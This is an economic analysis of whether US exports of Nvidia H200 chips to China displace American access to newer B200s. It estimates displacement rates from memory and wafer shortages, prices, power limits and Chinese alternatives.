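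Newer chips also use less electricity per operation. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to IFP, while Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s. At FP8, the B200 server performs about 1.6 times as many operations per watt. Before cooling and other overheads, servers for 75,000 B200s would draw up to 134 megawatts, and servers for 100,000 H200s would draw up to 128 megawatts. American companies would get about 70% more computing power from the B200s for 5% more electricity.

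## How much of an export order is met by new production

IFP's ratio of 1.7 for the H200 is based on an assumed displacement rate of 100%, meaning that every memory stack in an exported chip is taken from another buyer. The actual rate depends on how strongly output and demand respond to price. If sellers hold prices down and ration instead, the rate depends on how they divide their supply among buyers.

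### When price decides who gets the chips

Suppose the price of memory stacks settles where supply equals demand. If a foreign customer then orders a small extra quantity, *x*, the price rises a little, so producers make more and other buyers buy less. The extra production and the reduction in other buyers' purchases must add up to *x*.

Let *Q* be output before the order and *S* the supply elasticity. Let *D* be the demand elasticity of the other buyers, the percentage by which their purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If the price rises by a fraction *r*, producers add S × r × Q and other buyers give up D × r × Q, so

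x = (S + D) × r × Q.

The displacement rate is the part that other buyers give up, divided by the whole order:

displacement rate = (D × r × Q) ÷ x = D ÷ (S + D).

For example, if an order equals 1% of output, the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 0.25, the price rises by 0.8%. Other buyers cut their purchases by 0.8% of output and producers make 0.2% more, so the displacement rate is 80%.

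The table applies the formula to an order for 100,000 H200s, with a demand elasticity of 1 and IFP's exchange rate of 0.75.

| Supply elasticity | Displacement rate | B200s displaced | Compute loss ratio (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 60,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 37,500 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 25% | 18,750 | 0.43 |

The displacement rate depends only on how elastic supply is relative to demand. The compute loss ratio is above 1 when supply is less than about 0.7 times as elastic as demand, which is equivalent to a displacement rate above 59%.

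Demand elasticity matters as much as supply elasticity for the displacement rate, though it gets less attention in this debate. If AI companies would buy almost as many chips at a higher price, the displacement rate can be low even when supply responds little to price. If the supply and demand elasticities are both 0.25, the displacement rate is 50%. An export order for 1% of output would then also raise the price other buyers pay for all their chips by 2%.

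The formula is meant for small orders. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, and those would need 12 million memory stacks. A memory maker that could produce enough extra stacks for the first 100,000 chips might be unable to produce any more for the rest, so the displacement rate would rise as the order grew.

### When sellers ration

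Much of the market in 2026 does not clear by price. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its 2026 HBM by December 2025, according to MarketBeat (2025), so a Chinese order placed in February 2026 could not raise the price of those stacks. Micron has since signed longer contracts, which chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra described in June on the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Most run for five years and commit the customer to pay for a fixed volume whether or not it takes delivery. The largest generally cap the price of existing products at spring 2026 market levels.

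Wafer prices also seem too low to clear the market. IFP reports that some customers were offering TSMC double the regular price, whereas TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put the expected price increase for the second half of the year at 15%.

When the price can't adjust, the seller's allocation rule, rather than elasticities, determines who goes without. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips a month and sells them at a fixed price, while its customers want 1,500. A foreign buyer then asks for another 100. If the factory fills the same share of every order, each buyer gets 62.5% of what it asked for, so the foreign buyer receives 62.5 chips and the others receive 937.5 instead of 1,000. If the factory serves its existing customers first, the foreign buyer gets nothing and the others lose nothing. Because output stays at 1,000 under either rule, any chip the foreign buyer receives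 is one that another customer would have bought.

Rationing also changes who bears the loss. Higher prices drive out the buyers who value the chips least, whereas under rationing a company with an urgent need can lose out to one with an older contract. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Micron's latest earnings call, says that by the end of September 2026 customers had committed to buy more than 75% of the company's 2027 output. If those commitments hold, an export order for 1% of that output would take more than 4% of what is left for everyone else.

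Order books also become a less reliable measure of demand, because a buyer who expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order twice as much. Reports that demand is some multiple of capacity are therefore good evidence that prices are below the market-clearing level, but they may overstate how many chips buyers would pay for. Contracts that require payment regardless of delivery are better evidence, because exaggerating demand in them is expensive.

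### Wafers and packaging in 2026

In November 2025, C.C. Wei said that demand for TSMC's 3nm wafers was three times the available capacity, according to IFP. The older 5nm lines that make Hopper and Blackwell dies were also full, and industry sources expected both the 3nm and 5nm lines to run at 100% through at least the first half of 2026.

TSMC expanded its 3nm capacity, but not enough to fill customers' orders. IFP cited forecasts that this capacity would reach between 140,000 and 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and TechNode reported 160,000 to 175,000 as early as the second quarter. In June Wei told reporters that supply was "a little bit tight" and that TSMC was speeding up its expansion to avoid becoming the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later he said the shortfall was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析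 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, in Chinese).

Packaging followed a similar course. TSMC said in late 2025 that its CoWoS lines were sold out into 2026, and it reportedly could not supply all the capacity Broadcom had requested for Google. Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for the year. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported that CoWoS was still short in September, as were 3nm and 2nm wafers. By then TSMC was moving capacity between customers, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, got more 3nm wafers because it had sent more AI chip designs for manufacture.

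*Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls TSMC's plan to add capacity "unprecedented". *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's dollar revenue is on course to grow by 44% in 2026. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, but TSMC is plainly producing more as well.

Supply can grow this way without being elastic. TSMC decided on most of its 2026 capacity before Washington allowed H200 sales to China, and would have added it anyway. The displacement rate depends on whether one more order leads to more wafers, and a company already running all its machines can't make many more.

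TSMC can shift wafers from phones to AI chips, so the supply of wafers for AI chips is somewhat more flexible than the total supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would use about 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to IFP. To the extent that an extra AI order speeds up that shift, phone buyers lose the wafers. The displacement rate may then be close to 100% across the whole market but lower for AI chips.

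### Memory in 2026

All three HBM makers had sold their 2026 output in advance, according to IFP, and Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only 50% to 66% of customers' demand for memory. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly half by the end of 2026, to around 250,000 wafers a month. But Samsung has about a fifth of the market, so this would add about 10% to total capacity, most of it for HBM4 rather than the HBM3e used in an H200. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM factories, which IFP expected to reach mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

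Micron has repeatedly pushed back its forecast for the end of the memory shortage. In December 2025, it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026, according to the *MU Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. In June, it expected tight supply to last beyond 2027 and to improve gradually in 2028. On 30 September, Mehrotra said that memory would be much tighter in Micron's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and that he could not see when supply and demand would balance, even with the cleanrooms the industry plans to add.

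Micron's forecasts deserve some suspicion, because a company selling five-year contracts benefits when customers expect a long shortage. But its customers seem to believe the forecasts. Their deposits and other financial commitments under the contracts rose from $22 billion in June to $32 billion in September, most of it in cash.

Micron's figures also allow a rough estimate of supply elasticity. Revenue in the financial year that ended on 3 September was 3.5 times the previous year's. Micron expects the industry's shipments of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, to grow by a little over 20% in 2026. If Micron's own volumes grew by 23%, its average price rose to about 2.8 times the earlier level, and

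supply elasticity ≈ ln(1.23) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 0.2.

A demand elasticity of 1 would give a displacement rate of about 83% and a compute loss ratio of about 1.4 for the H200. An elasticity of 0.3 would give a displacement rate of 60%, just above the threshold at which the United States loses more than China gains.

This estimate is crude. Memory makers had planned much of the growth before prices rose sharply, which makes supply look more elastic than it is. A shift towards more expensive products makes the price increase look larger, and so makes supply look less elastic. The first error is probably the more serious. Micron raised its forecast for the industry's 2026 shipments only slightly between spring and June, and in its latest quarter it kept 87 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs. Margins like that would have led memory makers to expand if they could do so within a year.

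As with wafers, however, the supply of HBM can grow faster than the supply of memory as a whole if other customers get less memory so that AI companies can have more. Micron expected PC and smartphone sales to fall in 2026, and it said server makers were putting slightly less memory than planned in each server so that they could ship more servers. According to IFP, Nvidia was reportedly going to cut production of some gaming cards by 30% to 40% to free memory for AI chips.

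When ordinary memory is as profitable as HBM, as it was in March, only part of the memory for an extra H200 order comes from products such as laptops, and the rest comes from other AI chips such as B200s. That may be changing, since Micron says the prices it has agreed for most of its 2027 HBM are much higher than this year's and have narrowed the gap in margins between HBM and ordinary memory. If HBM becomes the more profitable product, an extra H200 order will take more of its memory from laptops and less from B200s.

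### A comparison with natural gas

The United States had a similar argument about natural gas exports a decade earlier. American law requires the Energy Department to approve them unless it finds they are against the public interest, and manufacturers and households benefited from cheap gas. In 2014 the department asked its statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), to estimate where the gas for additional exports would come from.

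EIA's *Effect of Increased Levels of Liquefied Natural Gas Exports* (2014) examines three scenarios specified by the Energy Department, with exports of 12, 16 and 20 billion cubic feet a day, growing by 2 billion a year from 2015. EIA added a slower version of the largest scenario. It ran all four through its model of the American energy system under five sets of assumptions, including plentiful gas, scarce gas, faster economic growth and early closure of coal and nuclear plants. In each run it imposed the extra exports, added 10% for the gas used in liquefaction, and compared production, consumption and prices with a run that had only the exports EIA expected.

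EIA's *Increased natural gas production would meet most demand from added LNG exports* (2014) projects that new production would meet 60% to 80% of the added demand from 2015 to 2040 in all but one combination of scenarios. The full study gives a range of 61% to 84%. Power stations would free up another 9% to 17% by burning less gas, and most of the rest would come from other American users and from Canada. Under EIA's central assumptions, producers' prices would be 4% to 11% higher.

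The displacement rate was therefore between 20% and 40%, or a little less after allowing for Canadian gas. In the formula, this means supply was 1.5 to 4 times as elastic as demand. If the same rate applied to chips, other buyers would lose only 0.34 to 0.68 units of computing power for each unit China gained from an exported H200.

These are a model's projections averaged over 26 years, whereas the argument about chips concerns the next two or three. EIA projected the largest price effects in the first decade, while exports were still growing, and it thought the fastest export schedule "almost impossible". The scenarios with scarce gas are closest to the chip market of 2026. In those scenarios, producers struggled to expand, prices rose most and domestic users gave up the most gas.

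Gas producers can also expand in much smaller steps. Many companies drill for shale gas, and each new well is a modest investment that can start producing within months. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and produces nothing until the building, cleanroom and machines are in place. On the June call, Mehrotra blamed the slow growth of memory supply on long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electricity. New generations of memory also take more manufacturing steps, so memory makers get less extra output from upgrading existing lines and need more new buildings.

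TSMC's latest Tainan factory is due to start production some 15 to 20 months after it was announced, even though TSMC is building in its home country and builds such plants regularly. Gas might be a fair guide to how chip supply responds over a decade, but for an order that Nvidia fills this year, the displacement rate is likely to be much higher than for gas.

### Delayed chips and lost chips

An American buyer whose chip goes abroad usually gets another one later. Suppose a company receives a B200 six months late and had planned to replace it four years after the original delivery date, when newer chips would make it too expensive to run. If the company keeps to that plan, it gets 42 months of use instead of 48, an eighth less. It loses less if it runs the chip for six months longer.

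An eighth is too low if early months are worth more than later ones, as they are for a company racing to release a model. If the value of a month's service halves every *h* months, a chip that arrives *m* months late and has a planned life of *L* months loses

(1 − 2^(−m/h)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−L/h))

of its value. For a six-month delay and a four-year life, the loss is 21% if value halves every two years and 31% if it halves every year.

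The same adjustment applies to the compute loss ratio. If an H200 export delays B200s by six months and every month counts equally, other buyers lose 1.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.21, units of lifetime computing power for each unit that China gains. The delay would have to last about 28 months for the loss to equal the gain, or about 20 months if the value of computing power halves every two years.

The relevant delay from an export order is the remaining length of the chip shortage, which is longer than any one customer's extra wait. When Nvidia uses the memory for 75,000 B200s on a Chinese order, every later order in the queue moves back a little. By TPP, those chips amount to about 50,000 B300s, or four days of the output that IFP expected from Nvidia in 2026, so each later customer gets its chips four days late. Buyers as a group remain 75,000 chips short until suppliers have caught up with demand.

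Micron's forecasts imply a long shortage. If it ended with the company's 2028 financial year, around the end of August 2028, exporting an H200 made in March 2026 would have left other buyers short for about 30 months, slightly longer than the 28 months it takes for their loss to equal China's gain. For an H200 made in December 2026, they would be short for about 21 months, so China would gain more than they lost unless early months were worth considerably more than later ones. Both comparisons assume a displacement rate of 100%. At 80%, even the March chip would give China more lifetime computing power than other buyers lost, if every month counts equally.

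Some delays cause permanent losses. A company that can't get chips may drop a project or lose its customers to a rival, and more chips in 2028 won't reverse either loss.

### Whether expected orders add capacity

The discussion so far has assumed that suppliers did not expect the export order. But part of the growth argument for exports depends on suppliers expecting orders years ahead. They could then build factories partly for Chinese customers, and those factories would still be there after the customers stopped buying.

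Suppliers do build new capacity when customers commit to buying. Micron expects to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going to new buildings. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said long-term contracts had given the company enough confidence in future demand to start on plants that take years to complete. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that Wei likewise attributed TSMC's latest 3nm factory to strong customer demand.

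Chinese orders for H200s have been very different from those contracts, because either the US or Chinese government can stop a sale. A supplier would be rash to start a factory for 2028 on the basis of these orders, and by then Chinese customers will probably want a newer chip.

More orders also have little effect on a company that is already building as fast as it can. Extra Chinese demand won't increase the number of trained construction workers or speed up permits. A supplier could respond to that demand by planning another plant for 2029 or 2030, if it thought American demand might have weakened by then and wanted a second source of orders. In that case, the exports would increase supply mainly when American buyers had less need for it.

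The best evidence that exports lead to new production would be a contract, signed before a supplier approved a new plant, in which Nvidia promised to buy additional memory or wafers for Chinese customers. The supplier's internal forecasts could show whether it would have built the plant without the Chinese volume. A rise in capital spending in the same year as a rise in exports is much weaker evidence, because American demand has also been rising. Micron, for example, raised its spending in September, when licensed sales to China were a small part of Nvidia's business.

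Nvidia's halt in November provides another test. If SK Hynix or TSMC now postpones a plant even though American orders haven't fallen, Chinese demand was probably helping to support that plant. If neither company changes its plans, the result will be harder to interpret, because Hopper sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Suppliers might ignore the loss of such small orders but still respond to the loss of larger ones.

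## Whether American buyers would receive and use the freed chips

An export order reduces American computing power only if Americans would otherwise have received the chips and used them. IFP assumes both in its ratio of 1.7 for the H200. But Nvidia also sells to other countries, and some American data centres have been held up by a lack of electricity rather than chips.

### The American share of the next chip

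IFP supports its assumption with the estimate that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that share in a dataset of 500 large systems, and Epoch AI put China second with 15% as of May 2025. If Americans received 75% of the B200s displaced by an H200 order, they would lose

0.75 × 1.7 ≈ 1.3

units of computing power for each unit China gained. Buyers in other countries would lose the remaining 0.4.

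The 75% may be slightly too high. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That would lower the ratio to 1.2.

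However, both percentages count China in the total, and Chinese companies can't legally buy B200s. Without China, the American share is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%, by the customs estimate and 75 ÷ 85, or 88%, by the older one. The ratio is then between 1.4 and 1.5. Smugglers would probably take some of the freed B200s to China anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025.

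Americans lose more computing power than China gains only if the displacement rate multiplied by the American share exceeds about 59%. Micron's figures suggest a displacement rate of 83%. With an American share of 80%, the product is 67%, and Americans lose 1.1 times as much computing power as China gains. If the displacement rate is 60% instead, they lose 0.8 times as much.

An average share can also be a poor guide to who gets the next chip. Suppose Nvidia plans to make 1,000 chips, with 800 (80%) for American customers and 200 for customers abroad, but then loses the parts for 100 of them. If it cuts every order by the same percentage, American customers lose 80 chips. If it protects its largest American customers, they may lose none. If it has guaranteed its foreign deliveries, American customers lose all 100.

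Recent purchases suggest that American buyers have received a large share of additional chips. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, so they must have acquired more than 71% of the capacity added in between. These figures measure ownership, and some of the chips are in data centres abroad. Tighter export controls may raise the American share further. In late November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

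Other countries are planning very large data centres, which could reduce the share of freed chips that American buyers receive. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a French campus for about 500,000 chips and an Indian one for about 450,000, although Epoch AI inferred the Indian number from the planned electricity supply. Demand from China's neighbours may also rise when China can't buy. Carmen Li, founder of the data company Silicon Data, told S&P Global (2025) that cloud prices in the region rose after China lost access to H100s. Some of the B200s freed by refusing a Chinese order could therefore go to other Asian countries.

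### Phone makers and Gulf states

If memory is the scarce input, the chips competing most directly for an H200's HBM stacks all come from American companies. Apple and Qualcomm are obvious candidates for any TSMC capacity that Nvidia gives up, since together they supplied about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to IFP, but they can't put HBM stacks in a phone.

Phone makers matter more if wafers are scarce. If they took 20% of the freed wafers and American AI companies bought 80% of the AI chips made from the rest, those companies would receive 64% of the freed capacity. This would lower the compute loss ratio for logic dies from 1.14 to 0.73. If Nvidia kept the wafers for its own Blackwells, phone makers would get none and the ratio would be 0.91.

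Gulf states also want Nvidia's newest chips. In November 2025, Trump said the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. That month, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Blackwells to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, S&P Global reported. IFP's March report concerns sales to China, but its method also works for sales to the Gulf.

If all 35,000 chips were B200s, they would contain 280,000 memory stacks, enough for about 46,700 H200s. With memory supply fixed, each B200 sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for everyone else, and American buyers would bear about 0.8 of that loss. Each H200 sent to China displaces 0.75 of a B200, and American buyers lose 0.6 of a B200. The Gulf sale therefore reduces American supply more per chip. Someone who objects to Chinese sales only because they reduce American supply should also object to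 the Gulf sale, unless American companies will use the chips there.

### What H200 prices show about American demand

For H200s already in stock, the main uncertainty is whether any American would have bought them. Reported prices vary widely.

| Price of one H200 | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Discounted price available to some customers | 17,000–19,000 |
| Nvidia's receipts from a Chinese sale after the 25% charge | 20,250 |
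| Reported price of Chinese orders | 27,000 |
| Online sellers in the United States | 30,000–34,000 |
| Chinese university purchase, October 2026 | about 65,000 |

The last price is from EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), which reports a tender for two cards at 437,350 yuan each. The conversion from yuan uses an approximate exchange rate.

IFP calculates that the gap between the Chinese price and the American online price totals $3 billion to $7 billion across 950,000 chips. But Americans were buying far fewer chips than that. Sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen to 23,000 a quarter by late 2025, and at that rate selling 950,000 would take about ten years. The rate is an estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales. IFP's cumulative sales totals come from Epoch AI's dataset, described in *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

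H200 rents rose while sales fell. IFP reports that the median on-demand rental price across 28 cloud providers rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 at the end of 2025. In February 2026, Nvidia said that cloud companies had sold all their Hopper capacity and much of their six-year-old Ampere capacity. Rents and sales can diverge because a cloud company filling a new building would rather install Blackwells, but its customers will rent whatever is already running. Rising rents are therefore good evidence of demand for computing power but weaker evidence of demand for new H200s.

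By autumn 2026, American buyers had become more likely to want new H200s at $27,000. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean-language report, gives a September rent of $4.56 on the trading platform Ornn and adds that companies unable to get enough Blackwells and Rubins were turning to the even older H100. EconoTimes put the H200's rent at $6.88 in late November.

A chip that costs $27,000 and is rented out around the clock earns back its price in 281 days at $4.00 an hour and in 163 days at $6.88. The owner also has to pay for the server, building, electricity and staff. Quoted rents are also unreliable. In October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even at half the November rent, though, an H200 would recover its purchase price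 in less than a year. At least one American cloud company with room for more servers would probably want one on those terms.

Under IFP's test, one such buyer is enough to show diversion, but the test can give the wrong answer even for a single chip. Nvidia might refuse an American's $27,000 offer to avoid undercutting its $30,000 price. The test counts this as a diversion, although blocking the export would leave the chip unsold. An American who offers only $22,000 fails the test, but Nvidia might accept that offer if it couldn't sell to China, in which case the export deprived that buyer of a chip.

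Even while exports were legal, Nvidia would have had a reason to prefer the $22,000 offer, because a Chinese sale at $27,000 leaves it with $20,250 if it bears the whole charge. Yet it held hundreds of thousands of H200s in early 2026 while waiting for Beijing. Either few Americans would pay more than $20,250, or Nvidia was unwilling to lower its American prices. The first explanation supports the defenders of exports, and the discounts make it more plausible. If some large customers could already buy H200s for $17,000 to $19,000 and still bought few, a Chinese order at $27,000 was not depriving them of chips they would have bought.

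### What Nvidia earns from a memory stack

When Nvidia makes new chips, it has to decide which product gets the memory. An H200 sold for $27,000 brings in $4,500 for each of its six stacks. A B200 has eight, so it must sell for

8 × $4,500 = $36,000

to bring in as much per stack. If Nvidia bears the 25% charge, the H200 earns only $3,375 per stack and the B200 needs to sell for just $27,000.

The B200's other parts cost more, which raises the threshold. If everything except memory costs *c* for an H200 and *k* for a B200, the two chips are equally profitable per stack, after the charge, when the B200's price is

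27,000 + k − (4/3)c.

With costs of $3,000 for the H200 and $6,000 for the B200, for example, the threshold would be $29,000.

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the B200, but IFP's average price of $45,800 for all Blackwells is well above every threshold here. If the B200 sells for close to that, defenders of exports can argue that Nvidia's own interests protect American buyers, and that the company would make H200s only with parts it couldn't use in Blackwells.

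That protection depends on a low Chinese price. An H200 would have to sell for $45,800 before the charge to match the revenue from three quarters of a $45,800 Blackwell. Some Chinese buyers already pay more than that. The university's two cards cost about $65,000 each, and in late October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. These prices are high because legal imports are scarce, and they would fall if Beijing admitted the chips waiting in Hong Kong. But if Nvidia could charge $50,000 for large orders, it would earn more from China than from the American buyers it kept waiting.

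The memory can also be valued using rents. An H200 displaces 0.75 of a B200, so the loss ratio by rental value is 0.75 times the B200's rent divided by the H200's rent. The September rents in the table are from Ornn, as reported by 정. The November rents are from EconoTimes, with those for 21 November calculated back from the weekly changes.

| Date in 2026 | H200, dollars an hour | B200, dollars an hour | Loss ratio by rent |
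|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | 4.56 | 6.75 | 1.11 |
| 21 November | 6.00 | 9.09 | 1.14 |
| 28 November | 6.88 | 9.52 | 1.04 |

People renting chips pay 1.4 to 1.5 times as much for a B200 as for an H200, although the B200 is 2.3 times as fast at FP8. The B200s displaced by an H200 are therefore worth 4% to 14% more than the H200 by rental value, compared with 70% more by processor speed. If Americans would have received 80% of those B200s, the rental value they lose is slightly less than that of the exported H200.

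These rents may understate the B200's value to the largest AI developers, which link thousands of chips and can make better use of its faster connections. The H200's rent rose 14.7% in the last week of the table, so the lowest ratio may not last. But the rents suggest that comparing the chips by peak speed overstates what many ordinary customers lose.

### Space and electricity

American buyers also need space and power to run the chips. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had not really lacked processors in the past few years. "We were short the space or the power", she said, according to Brookings. A day later, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that power might be the bottleneck but that "at some point, it may move to chips". If both companies had kept waiting for electricity, extra B200s would have been of little use to them.

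Statements from early 2026 suggest the opposite. Microsoft said in January that "customer demand continues to exceed our supply", which could refer to a shortage of either chips or buildings. Amazon expected customers to claim nearly all of its Trainium3 chips by mid-year. Google said demand for its TPUs was so high that even eight-year-old ones were fully in use. Google's statement is the most informative of the three, because a company limited by electricity would want to replace its oldest chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Its continued use of old chips suggests that it couldn't get enough new ones, although replacing old servers also takes time.

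In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an unnamed institution's research, reported waits of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000 GPUs. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the shortages of wafers and memory that continued into the autumn. Overall, the evidence suggests that chip supply limited the American market as a whole more than power did in late 2026, though some companies were still waiting for power.

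Waiting for electricity remains expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates, using a model, that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. Companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner.

A company with no spare electricity could still use B200s to replace older chips, but it would gain less from them. Servers for 75,000 B200s draw up to 134 megawatts, enough to run about 105,000 H200s. Replacing those H200s with the B200s would raise the site's FP8 capacity from 208 million to 338 million teraflops, a gain of 130 million. Exporting 100,000 H200s would give China 198 million teraflops. If the export prevented the upgrade, the compute loss ratio would be 0.65, compared with 1.7 for a company that had an empty building with power.

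The United States probably has enough powered space for the chips that a small export order would displace. xAI's Colossus alone used 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and a power shortage at Microsoft doesn't prevent another company from installing the chips. An order for a million H200s, about the most that the BIS rule would allow, could displace 750,000 B200s, which need up to 1.3 gigawatts. That much spare capacity would be much harder to find quickly. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres, largely because of how soon the centres can open, so some of those B200s might go to the Gulf instead.

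## Weighing the American loss against the foreign gain

The adjustments to IFP's ratio of 1.7 for the H200 combine by multiplication. For each unit of computing power exported, American buyers lose

compute loss ratio × displacement rate × American share × powered share.

The American share is the fraction of the displaced chips that Americans would have received, and the powered share is the fraction of those chips they could have run. With a starting figure of 1.7, Americans lose more than China receives only if the product of the displacement rate, American share and powered share is more than 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.59.

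### Seven cases

The table applies the formula to newly made H200s. The results in the last column are this report's own arithmetic, not published estimates.

| Case | Compute loss ratio | Displacement rate | American share | Powered share | American loss per unit exported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's maximum | 1.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Americans get three quarters of the B200s | 1.7 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 1.28 |
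| New production also fills half the order | 1.7 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Displacement rate from Micron's figures | 1.7 | 83% | 80% | 100% | 1.13 |
| Micron's figures, a quarter of the B200s without power | 1.7 | 83% | 80% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Micron's figures, memory goes into B300s | 1.14 | 83% | 80% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Displacement rate typical of natural gas | 1.7 | 30% | 80% | 100% | 0.41 |

The displacement rate affects the result most. With an American share of 80% and no power shortage, increasing the rate from 30% to 100% raises the loss from 0.41 to 1.36. Estimates of the American share range only from about 75% to 88%, which changes the loss by about a sixth. The compute loss ratio could matter as much as the displacement rate in later years, because it doubles to 3.4 if American developers do all their work in FP4.

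If the American share is 80%, the American loss is larger than China's gain only when the displacement rate exceeds 73%. Some estimates based on Micron's figures are above that rate and some are below it. For displacement rates between 60% and 100% and American shares between 75% and 88%, the loss is about 0.8 to 1.5 times China's gain. IFP's claim that the United States loses more than China gains is therefore plausible for H200s made in 2026, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Howell says in the CSIS article that limited H200 production is "not a direct trade-off" for American customers. This implies a displacement rate near zero, which fits Rubin better than the B200.

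The formula can count a power shortage twice, once in the American share and again in the powered share. A cloud company with no spare electricity may not order B200s, in which case Nvidia sells them abroad and the American share falls. The powered share should therefore be reduced only for chips that American companies would have bought and then left idle or used to replace older ones. A site that has to switch off H200s to make room for B200s gains about 38% as much computing power as an empty site with power, so its powered share is 38%.

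For H200s sold from stock, the compute loss ratio is at most 1, and the displacement rate is the fraction of the chips that someone else would have bought.

### What an H200 adds to China's computing power

The formula treats an H200's full speed as China's gain. The gain is smaller if the buyer would otherwise have found computing power elsewhere. Suppose a Chinese company that receives an H200 gives up other computing power equal to a fraction *r* of the chip's own. China then gains only 1 − r, and the American loss for each unit of net Chinese gain is

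American loss per unit exported ÷ (1 − r).

With an American loss of 1.13 and *r* of 0.3, the ratio rises to 1.6. But the case for blocking the sale is weaker, because China gains less and Americans lose the same amount as before. So the ratio can't be the only measure of whether a sale is worth making.

The value of *r* depends on what the H200 replaces. Chinese companies have three main alternatives: chips made in China, smuggled Nvidia chips and computing power rented from data centres abroad.

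H200 exports are unlikely to replace many Chinese-made chips in the short run, because Chinese factories can already sell what they make. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. In December 2025, IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips in 2026 would be only 1% to 2% of American output, and argued that imports would therefore add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic production. It also noted that Beijing creates demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules, so Huawei would keep its customers whatever exports Washington allowed.

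McGuire reached a similar conclusion by testing assumptions that favoured Huawei. In the central forecast, Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026 and produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. Doubling Huawei's production raises that figure only to 4% or 5%. Epoch AI expects the gap to last through this decade even if Huawei keeps to its plans and Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, but its first chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

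Chinese officials have also tried to steer the two kinds of chip to different uses. According to AsiaOne, in July 2026 they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while asking companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This fits the chips' strengths. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, cites a report in China's Securities Times that the H100 and H200 are still better suited to training-heavy work. If companies follow the policy, H200s used for training will replace few Huawei chips.

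An H200 exported to China might replace weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and have a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Those cards also need wafers and memory, so estimates that cover only the H200 leave out part of the supply that exports to China may take from other buyers.

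### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives China more computing power than one might expect from Huawei's limited output, but estimates of the amount vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have supplied most of China's AI computing power at the time.

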